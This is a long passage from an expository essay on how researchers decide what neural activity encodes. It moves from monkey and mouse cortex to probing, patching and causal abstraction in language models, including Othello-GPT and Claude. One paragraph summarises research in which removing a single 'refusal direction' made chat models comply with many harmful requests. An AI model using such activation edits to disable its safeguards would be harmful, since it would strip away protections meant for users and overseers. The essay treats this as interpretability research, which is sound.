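It is tempting to conclude that the monkey relies on only a few neurons. If its brain averaged N equally sensitive neurons with independent noise, its d′ would be √N times that of one neuron, so 100 neurons would make it ten times as sensitive. But neurons often share noise. If the noise of every pair has a correlation of ρ, then

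d′ of the group = d′ of one neuron × √( N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) )

With ρ = 0.1, 100 neurons are only about 3 times as sensitive as one, and adding more cannot raise this above √10, about 3.2. Britten and colleagues therefore left two possibilities open: a small number of independent neurons, or a much larger number with partly shared noise.

Later work on MT found only a weak relation between the trial-to-trial fluctuations of single neurons and the monkeys' choices, which suggests that many neurons contribute. Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, simulated how the brain might pool them. A large pool can still match the sensitivity of a single neuron if enough additional noise enters when the brain makes the decision. The pool might also include neurons poorly suited to the display, which would dilute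 the signal. The match in sensitivity is compatible with all of these arrangements, so we can infer little from it about which neurons the monkey uses.

### Neurons that outperform the animal

The visual cortex can also contain far more information than an animal shows in its behaviour. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice that were looking at tilted patterns. They used linear regression to estimate the tilt from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. Single neurons were unreliable, but the combined estimate could distinguish tilts that differed by 0.35 degrees in the primary visual cortex and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas. In another laboratory's experiment, mice could distinguish tilts only if they were at least about 29 degrees apart.

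Stringer and colleagues found that neither the mice's arousal nor the properties of the stimuli could explain the difference. Variability in the primary visual cortex also didn't explain the variability of mice's choices in a discrimination task. They concluded that the later stages that read the visual cortex, rather than noise in the visual cortex itself, limit the mice's performance.

The size of the gap depends on the experiment as well as the mice. Marius Pachitariu, one of the researchers, said in Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* that recording more neurons and using more stimuli lets researchers measure finer differences. The gap may also be smaller for pictures that are hard to see. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that stimuli at the threshold of perception produced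 very few and very unreliable responses in the mouse visual cortex, although combining responses across neurons quickly helped.

The gap also doesn't show that the extra precision is useless. Stringer and colleagues suggest that mice may use it as a first step in some other computation, even if they can't report it. Baker and colleagues note that their rat could use the texture of the maze's walls if it were looking for a good place to climb out. An experiment with one task can only show that the animal doesn't use the information for that task.

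### Whether the activity and the animal go wrong together

A decoder's average accuracy can't identify the activity that an animal uses, because decoders can be equally accurate on used and unused activity. Researchers can learn more by testing whether the decoder and the animal fail on the same trials.

In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) scanned people's brains while they sorted objects into categories. The category could be decoded from activity patterns in both the early visual areas, which map the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, which responds to the shapes of objects. The category information in the lateral occipital complex was stronger when people answered correctly than when they made a mistake, but the information in the early areas showed no such link to performance.

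Panzeri and colleagues gave this idea a more general form in *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception* (2017). They called the relevant quantity intersection information, the part of the information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. To see why we need more than average accuracy, suppose that a monkey judges the direction of 100 displays and gets 80 right. Two neurons, A and B, each allow a decoder to get 80 right as well. (The numbers are invented.)

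| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder right, monkey right | 75 | 64 |
| Decoder right, monkey wrong | 5 | 16 |
| Decoder wrong, monkey right | 5 | 16 |
| Decoder wrong, monkey wrong | 15 | 4 |

The monkey is wrong on 15 of the 20 trials in which neuron A's activity indicates the wrong direction, but on only 5 of the 80 in which it indicates the correct one. For neuron B, the error rate is 20 per cent in both cases. So A is a good candidate for carrying information that the monkey uses, and B is a poor one.

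Neuron B's activity still matches the monkey's choice on 68 of the 100 trials, because the direction of the dots affects both. A correlation between activity and choice across all trials would therefore be misleading. We have to compare trials with the same stimulus.

Even neuron A might have no effect on the choice. If the monkey's attention sometimes lapses, A and the neurons that guide the choice could become unreliable together. A could also share noise with those neurons without contributing to the choice. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher's result has a similar weakness, since attentive people may have clearer patterns in the lateral occipital complex and also give better answers. A weak relation between a neuron's activity and the choice doesn't prove that the animal ignores the neuron, because a neuron that contributes along with thousands of others will rarely decide the outcome.

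*Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* extends the comparison to patterns that a linear decoder would miss, such as the product of two neurons' responses. It predicts that if the brain makes optimal use of these patterns, the more informative ones should correlate more strongly with the animal's choices. Recordings from the primary visual cortex of monkeys judging tilted stimuli were consistent with nearly optimal use. This test is stricter than checking whether activity correlates with choice at all, because it predicts how strong each correlation should be.

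### Comparing probes with a language model's answers

Researchers can ask a language model a question and probe its activations for the correct answer at the same time. Several recent studies have found that the probe does better than the model's own answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports that Orgad and colleagues (2025) could judge whether a model's answer was correct more accurately from its activations than from the answer itself, and that Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models encode whether they wrote a text but fail to report it. Villuri and colleagues (2026) attribute such gaps to a badly placed threshold. For example, a model might rate true statements as more plausible than false ones but still label every statement false.

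Laubrock, at the University of Potsdam, asked whether the answers fail even when we set the threshold aside, and whether post-training, which turns a model into an assistant, is responsible. He compared six base models, trained only to continue text, with their post-trained versions. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The models were two sizes of Gemma 3 and one each of Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. His paper is a single-author preprint, and other researchers can repeat only some of the work, because the texts for its main experiment are confidential, under copyright or written by students who haven't consented to publication.

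In the main experiment, each model read German texts and had to say whether a human or an AI had written each one. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock measured how strongly the model preferred the answer "AI" to "human" as the difference between the two answers' log probabilities. He then calculated d′ from how well these preferences separated human from AI texts. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that the model's preference for "AI" tended to be stronger for human texts than for AI texts.

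| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Answers of base models, d′ | Answers of post-trained models, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

A d′ of 1.35 means that, given one text of each kind, the probe would rank them correctly about 83 per cent of the time. The lowest value in the table, −1.01 for Qwen3 on the newspaper segments, corresponds to 24 per cent. A general bias towards "human" can't explain this, because it would shift the preferences for all the texts equally. But these values don't measure how often the models' final answers were right, and in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts.

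On the same prompt, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change across the six models was −0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. When two other versions of the prompt were included, the mean change was −0.29. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with every version, so the results support a decrease on average but not in every model.

It is less clear that the models "represented" authorship, except in the technical sense. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the same information could be read directly from the text. The cues also differed between kinds of text. Probes trained on newspaper segments in the Gemma models ranked the chat messages slightly the wrong way round, with a median d′ of about −0.46. A model could therefore do worse than chance on the chats because it looked for the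 signs of an AI-written newspaper article, rather than because it misread a general representation of authorship, which may not exist.

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts an AI had written. An ideal observer who hears that the share is 80 per cent instead of 20 should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The increase was only 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models, compared with 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. This is partly because the post-trained models had more extreme preferences in general. The size of the effect also depended on the wording.

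### Statements with "not"

Laubrock used public sets of true and false statements so that others could repeat the test. One set contains 748 pairs of negated statements about geography, such as the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The highest d′ this test can measure is 4.54.

| Model | Probe of base model | Answers of base model | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
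| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes ranked almost every pair correctly in every base model, but four of the base models did much worse when answering. Post-training improved the answers of all four. The results for the Gemma base models are less reliable because they gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

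A further probe suggests what the poor answers may have depended on. Laubrock trained it on statements without "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement has no "not". A researcher who tested only the simple statements might have concluded that the probe's direction represents truth. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly more often than not in OLMo 2 and nearly always in Apertus. Laubrock did not test whether the base models' answers followed this direction statement by statement.

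For affirmative statements about various facts, the base models' answers were already closer to the probes, and post-training changed them little. In OLMo 2, for instance, d′ was 1.79 for the answers and 2.15 for the probe. Post-training helped most where the activations contained a correct answer that the output didn't reflect.

### Where post-training changed the models

To locate the changes, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other, and copied activations between versions. The results contradict the idea that post-training changes only the last step, in which the model chooses a word.

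On the textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after. A hybrid with the bottom 8 of its 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned version had a d′ of 0.59, and the reverse hybrid had a d′ of −0.50. So most of the difference came from the weights in the bottom layers. But both hybrids fell outside the range of the two original versions, so combining layers from different versions also affects d′.

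A language model computes activations for every word or part of a word in the prompt, and the activations at each position can draw only on earlier positions. Information about the text must therefore reach the answer through the positions after the text. Laubrock copied layer 16 activations from the base version of Apertus into the fine-tuned version. Copying the activations for the text changed almost nothing (−0.11), while copying those for the question and answer cue after it restored the base version's performance (0.41). The pattern at this layer was the same in OLMo 2. In the lower layers, the activations for the text carried part of the change in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

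For the negated statements, the improvement was also located at the positions after the statement by about the middle of the network, in all four models he traced. In lower layers, the activations for the statement itself mattered too. In OLMo 2, copying only these activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 produced 82 per cent of the improvement. In the other three models, the effect of this copying peaked at between 19 and 45 per cent. "Represented but misread" therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning also changed how the model processed the statement, and the base model's own upper layers could make good use of the result.

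### Changing what the answers follow

The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 included 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true or false, but Laubrock found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text. This difference might explain why post-training improved one judgement and not the other. To test whether training examples can have this effect, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 questions about the authorship of German news texts. The labels for these questions were correct in one condition and random in another.

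| Texts in the test | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels made the answers far better on everything except the chats, where the answers got worse. But a probe trained on the chats could still separate them about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32. The model had apparently learned to answer from the signs of AI authorship in news, which are misleading in chats.

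Laubrock tested this explanation on individual messages. He trained a probe on news texts in the original base model and used it to score the 300 chats. The scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The first correlation was about as strong among the human messages alone (0.70) and the AI messages alone (0.63), so the probe and the answers didn't agree merely because both followed the true authorship. Comparing trials with the same stimulus serves the same purpose for neurons A and B.

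A classifier based on word frequencies in the news predicted the answers less well, with a correlation of 0.32, and controlling for it left the probe's correlation almost unchanged at 0.63. The answers therefore seem to follow something beyond individual words that the base model already computed about the texts. The experiment doesn't explain the decline after the official post-training, which ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce at this smaller scale. The correlation also doesn't show which activations the answers depend on, since many different activations could rank the chats similarly.

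## Evidence from intervention: changing the activity

Laubrock's correlations could not identify which activations a model's answers depend on. An experimenter can find these by changing the activity while keeping the input the same. If the output then changes, the activity affects the output. The causal sense of a code requires this effect, and a tuning curve can't establish it.

### Stimulating motion-sensitive cortex

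In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome used a weak electric current to change the activity in MT, the area of the monkey's cortex where single neurons can be as sensitive to motion as the animal itself. MT neurons are grouped in columns by preferred direction of motion, so a weak current mostly excites neurons with the same preference. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes this experiment and related ones.

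The monkeys did the same task as in Britten and colleagues' experiment. They watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved in one of two opposite directions, and judged which direction it was. One of the two was the direction to which the neurons near the electrode responded most strongly. The monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point until the dots vanished, then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a current of 10 microamperes through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible.

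The current made the monkeys report the preferred direction more often. The researchers expressed this bias as the percentage of extra dots, all moving in the preferred direction, that would have had the same effect. It was 7.7 per cent in one experiment and 20.1 per cent in another. These are large effects, because in one recording session a monkey judged the direction correctly 82 per cent of the time when only about 6 per cent of the dots moved together.

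The current had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it pushed the reports towards the preferred direction. If each effect had been equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 35 million tries.

Eye movements caused by the current, or a bias towards one answer, are unlikely to explain the effect, because the positions of the lights varied widely between experiments and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The effect also shrank or vanished when the dots lay outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons respond to. In one case, stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, biased a monkey's choices in opposite directions. Later work found that stimulation also speeds up choices of the preferred direction and slows choices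 of the other.

Damage to MT is weaker evidence on its own. When the researchers injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT, a monkey needed 3 to 8 times as many dots moving together on the affected side of its visual field. Its ability to judge the orientation of a stationary pattern there did not change. But Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might only have supplied a steady excitation that some other area needs to make the judgement. Steady excitation could not explain why stimulating different columns pushes the monkey's reports in different directions. The monkey also recovered within a week, and even a monkey that lost all of MT on one side recovered partly, so other pathways must contribute to these judgements.

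### What links a neuron to a judgement

In *Sense and the Single Neuron*, Parker and Newsome (1998) set out the evidence that would link a group of neurons to a perceptual judgement. Researchers should measure the neurons' responses and the subject's judgements in comparable ways. During the task, the neurons must respond differently to the different stimuli, reliably enough to account for the subject's precision. When the same stimulus is repeated, fluctuations in their firing should predict the subject's answers. Interfering with their firing should change the answers, and removing the neurons should cause some deficit, even if slight or temporary. Their firing should not depend on which movement the subject uses to respond.

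The list combines decoding, comparison with behaviour and intervention because each leaves open a question that another can test. MT neurons do well on these tests, although fluctuations in their activity only weakly predict a monkey's choices.

But neurons could meet all these criteria and we still might not know what their activity represents. It might represent the movement of objects in the world or of the image across the retina. In this task the two coincide, because the monkey keeps its eyes still. An experimenter could separate them by having the monkey move its eyes past stationary dots. Stimulation alone can't separate them, since the current excites the same neurons whichever description is right. A cause of behaviour need not have the content that the experimenter assigns to it, and philosophers disagree about what determines that content.

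The comparison with extra dots measures how strongly the current influenced a choice between two options. It does not show whether the monkey saw more motion, because a monkey that saw no more motion but felt inclined towards one answer could produce the same results.

Stimulation is also a crude imitation of normal activity. The electrode delivered 200 pulses a second to whichever neurons were nearby, a pattern that a cloud of dots would probably never produce. The effect on later neurons shows that they receive signals from MT and respond differently to different columns, but not that they normally use the spike counts that an experimenter decodes.

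### Removing a property from a network

Researchers can intervene much more precisely in an artificial network. They can set any activation to any value and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged.

One approach is to remove a property and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. If the probe's weights form the vector w, then subtracting

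(w·h / w·w) w

from an activation vector h leaves a vector to which that probe is blind. For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so they trained one, removed its direction as well, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common category. They then let BERT predict words from what was left.

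Removing hundreds of directions from a vector of 768 numbers can reduce a model's accuracy whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison. Removing the directions for coarse part of speech (12 categories) cut the share of words BERT identified from about 94 per cent to about 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to about 90 per cent. BERT's performance therefore depended on part of speech, or on something closely tied to it.

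A probe could also detect the start of phrases with about 85 per cent accuracy, but removing that information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much BERT depended on it.

If nouns tend to share other features, removing part of speech removes some of those too, and the random directions don't control for that, so an effect may come from losing those features. A nonlinear reader may also still recover a property after every linear probe has failed, so an intervention without an effect does not prove that the network ignores the property. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, report that in nine models, activations for Yami, an Austronesian language, showed a regularity that grouped it with related and other low-resource languages. But interventions on neurons specific to particular languages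 had no demonstrated advantage over interventions on random ones. They conclude only that this kind of intervention could not use the regularity, not that the models don't use it.

### Replacing activations and adding directions

Activation patching replaces activity instead of deleting it. Suppose a language model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and "Rome" when asked for the capital of Italy. A researcher copies the activations of one part of the model from the France run into the Italy run. If the answer becomes "Paris", the copied activations were enough to change it.

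This doesn't show that the part is necessary. Suppose the name of the country reaches the output by two routes, and the model outputs "Paris" if either route carries "France". Copying the activity on one route from the French run into the Italian run changes the answer to "Paris". But copying it from the Italian run into the French run leaves the answer as "Paris", because the other route still carries "France". If the model outputs "Paris" only when both routes carry "France", the first copy has no effect and the second changes the answer. Researchers who patch in only one direction can therefore overlook a part that matters or mistake one of several routes for the only one.

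A researcher can also add a direction that occurred in neither run. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Adding this direction made 13 chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with many harmful ones. The direction clearly controls refusal, but it is harder to say whether it stands for harm, for caution or for the opening words of a refusal, because all of these would separate the two sets of requests.

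In most of these experiments, the edit has to change only the next word. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether an edit could change a longer prediction. They trained a network to predict the motion of two colliding discs, partly on trajectories in which a disc's velocity had suddenly changed. They then edited the network's hidden state of 192 numbers once, along four directions, to give a disc a different velocity, and let the network run for 12 steps without further observations of the discs. The predicted motion followed the new course well enough to pass their preregistered tests, which included comparisons with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

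The same kind of edit failed those controls when Liu and Chen used it to move a disc instead of changing its velocity. The effect of a successful edit also spread quickly to the rest of the hidden state. They therefore describe the four directions as a place to intervene and do not claim that the network stores velocity there.

### The network that played Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves determines the board, but it doesn't directly give each disc's current colour, which may have changed several times since the disc was placed.

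Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, such as "D3", with no information about the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves. It did almost as well when the training games left out a quarter of the possible openings, so it had not simply memorised games.

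They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of about 20 per cent at best, while probes with a hidden layer got this down to 1.7 per cent. The same probes were wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so they were not computing the board state on their own.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, which could otherwise have restored the old board from what earlier layers had computed. If the model used the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board, even though that board no longer agreed with the moves in the input.

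| | Errors with no edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Boards that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The errors are the average number of moves the model wrongly included or left out, judged by the edited board. The second row is more striking because the model could not have learned from any game which moves follow the boards in that row. It must therefore have combined the contents of squares in some general way.

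Neel Nanda soon explained why the linear probes had failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that the model keeps track of whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white.

| Player to move | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Theirs |
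| White | Theirs | Mine |

A direction that separates "mine" from "theirs" also separates black from white, but the two colours swap sides between Black's turns and White's. A linear probe for colour uses the same weights on every turn, so it fails, much as an observer who couldn't hear the tone learned nothing from the neuron that reversed its preference. A probe with a hidden layer can take account of whose turn it is. When Nanda and his colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the probes were almost perfect, and pushing the activations along one of their directions was enough to change the predicted moves as intended.

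Li and colleagues' edits worked even though they had described the activity in the wrong terms. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, and the nonlinear probe did this automatically. The simpler description came to light only because a weaker probe failed. A successful edit is good evidence that the activations matter, but several descriptions of what they stand for may fit the result equally well.

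Later work qualified the idea that the network has a model of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that it updates the board with many narrow rules, each tied to particular squares and patterns of discs, rather than one procedure for trapping discs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) tested whether Othello networks treat two different sequences of moves as equivalent when they lead to the same board. A network trained on random games did well, but one trained on real championship games did badly, although nearly all its moves were legal. Both results are compatible with the intervention evidence, because the network can use an internal board even if it computes that board with many narrow rules. However, those rules may produce a wrong board in unusual games.

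### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues (2021) developed causal abstraction in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* to test hypotheses about a whole computation, whereas the Othello edits test one square at a time. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether swapping activations in the network has the same effect as swapping the values of the matching variables in the algorithm.

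A network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. A researcher can't tell which from the outputs of normal runs, because both orders give the same total. So the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 and again on 4, 5 and 7, then copies a group of activations from the second run into the first.

| What the copied activations hold | Output after copying |
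|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The final total | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

The share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts measures how well the network matches the algorithm. This test is stricter than checking whether an edit has an effect, because the rest of the network must use the copied activations as that particular sum, whatever the third number is.

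The variable may not correspond to single units, so Distributed Alignment Search looks for a set of directions that corresponds to it. It rotates the activation vector, swaps the first few coordinates, rotates the vector back, and adjusts the rotation until as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. But because the search selects directions that change the output, it may find ones that the network does not normally use.

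Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a network receives a number x and computes three activations, (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second activation plus the third, so its output equals x. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. Now suppose we copy different parts of the activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

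| What the researcher copies | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The first activation | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The second activation | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third activation | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The sum of the first two | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher copies only the sum of the first two activations and leaves their difference unchanged. The sum rises from 1 to 5, and the increase is split evenly, so the activations become 3 and 2. The output changes exactly as it would if this direction carried x. But the information about x came from the first activation, which the network ignores, and the output changed because the intervention turned on the second, which had never been active. Copying both activations in full would not change the output. It is a warning sign when copying one direction has more effect than copying the whole group of activations it belongs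 to.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Swapping the activity along a single direction in one layer changed which name the model predicted, but swapping the whole layer's activity did not. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed their checks, and they did not reject the method in general.

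In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) gave examples of sensible explanations that would count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and argued that the cases found in practice came from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. This is a fair objection to the definition, but the check is still needed because, as the three-activation network shows, swaps can get a perfect score through a pathway that the network never uses.

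### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map between activations and variables to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be as complex as the researcher likes.

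As in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activations. It can then compute any variable in the hypothesised algorithm, put in the new value, and look up activations that make the rest of the network give the required output. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only supplies a label for each input and a way to produce each output. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used such maps to get a perfect score on sentences like the one about Mary and John from language models with random weights, which could not do the task themselves.

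One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. This blocks the trick, but it assumes that networks keep their variables in a simple format. If they don't, researchers will miss variables that the networks use, as the linear probes missed the colours in Othello. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the question to generalisation and prediction. A researcher can fit the map on some inputs and test it on quite different ones. A map that had memorised which activations go with which input should fail this test, so a fit that passes is informative again. However, a flexible map may still generalise because the map itself has learned the algorithm. Comparing the result with the same map on an untrained network would help to detect this.

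### How strong a causal claim is

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about networks, with refusal as their example. An associational claim is that the activations in a layer predict whether a model will refuse. An interventional claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on average over some set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is that, for a particular harmful prompt the model answered, a certain change to the activations would have made it refuse.

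Evidence for one kind of claim is not enough for the next. A probe supports the claim that activity corresponds to some variable, and patching or adding a direction supports the claim that changing the activity changes behavior. A third claim is that the activity caused the behavior on a particular occasion. Researchers can't establish this in brains, because they can never repeat a monkey's trial exactly. In a network without randomness, they can run the same prompt again with only the activity changed and see whether the output differs. Researchers often conclude from such a result that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, but they would also have to show that the model needs this part and that no other part does the same job.

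Joshi and colleagues also took 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the strength of each claim's wording with the strength of the method behind it. The wording was stronger than the method in 53.5 per cent of cases, usually by one step. The surveys of neuroscientists did not include this comparison.

The figure depends heavily on how the claims were coded, though. Joshi and colleagues counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, so someone who reports a probing result with "encodes" in the technical sense would seem to overclaim by two steps. They acknowledge this usage, and the share fell to 47 per cent when they stopped counting claims that went too far only because of conventional wording. Language models did the coding, with only moderate agreement between them, and people checked a minority of the claims against the papers. Joshi and colleagues say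 that the result concerns the field's vocabulary and is not evidence that its findings are wrong. It does suggest that readers of such papers often can't tell from the verb what kind of evidence supports a claim.

### Directions for words that a model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published an unusually thorough set of interventions on current models. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compares part of a model's activity with the global workspace, a hypothesised system in the brain that makes a few items of information available to many processes at once, including speech and reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

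Most probes learn a direction from examples that the researcher has labelled. Gurnee and colleagues instead define a direction by its effects. They consider a slight change to the activations h at layer ℓ and position t of a text, and calculate how much it would move the activations of the final layer at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 texts:

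J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the weights that turn final activations into word scores gives one direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Because of the averaging, the direction reflects a general tendency to output the word, whether or not the model is about to do so.

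The researchers intervene by measuring how much of each of two directions an activation contains and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Exchanging the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions changes the answer to 6. On 50 such questions, the exchange produced the answer matching the substituted concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

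The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 per cent of its depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines its number of legs.

They also tested whether these word directions matter more than the rest of the activity related to a concept. They found a vector for each concept without using the directions, then split it into the part that a few of the directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. They then swapped one concept for another along each part separately.

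| What they exchanged | Model names the new item when asked what it thought of | Answer to a two-step question changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| The word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part that word directions reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first column, success means that the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. The last row shows that the remainder worked mainly by altering the word directions in later layers. The results in the first column are less surprising than they look, because Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions for their effect on words. The results in the second column are better evidence, because the definition of the directions doesn't imply that the model will reason with a concept it never names.

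The researchers also made the same exchange in prompts that used a concept in different ways. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Pohl and colleagues wanted this kind of evidence, in which one pattern of activity guides several actions. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

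In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the direction for "Spanish" was active whatever the task. When this direction was swapped for the one for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Whether a model "uses" an active direction can therefore depend on the task.

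These results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), by two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory. They note that the study changed during their exchanges with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but it does not independently test the main claims.

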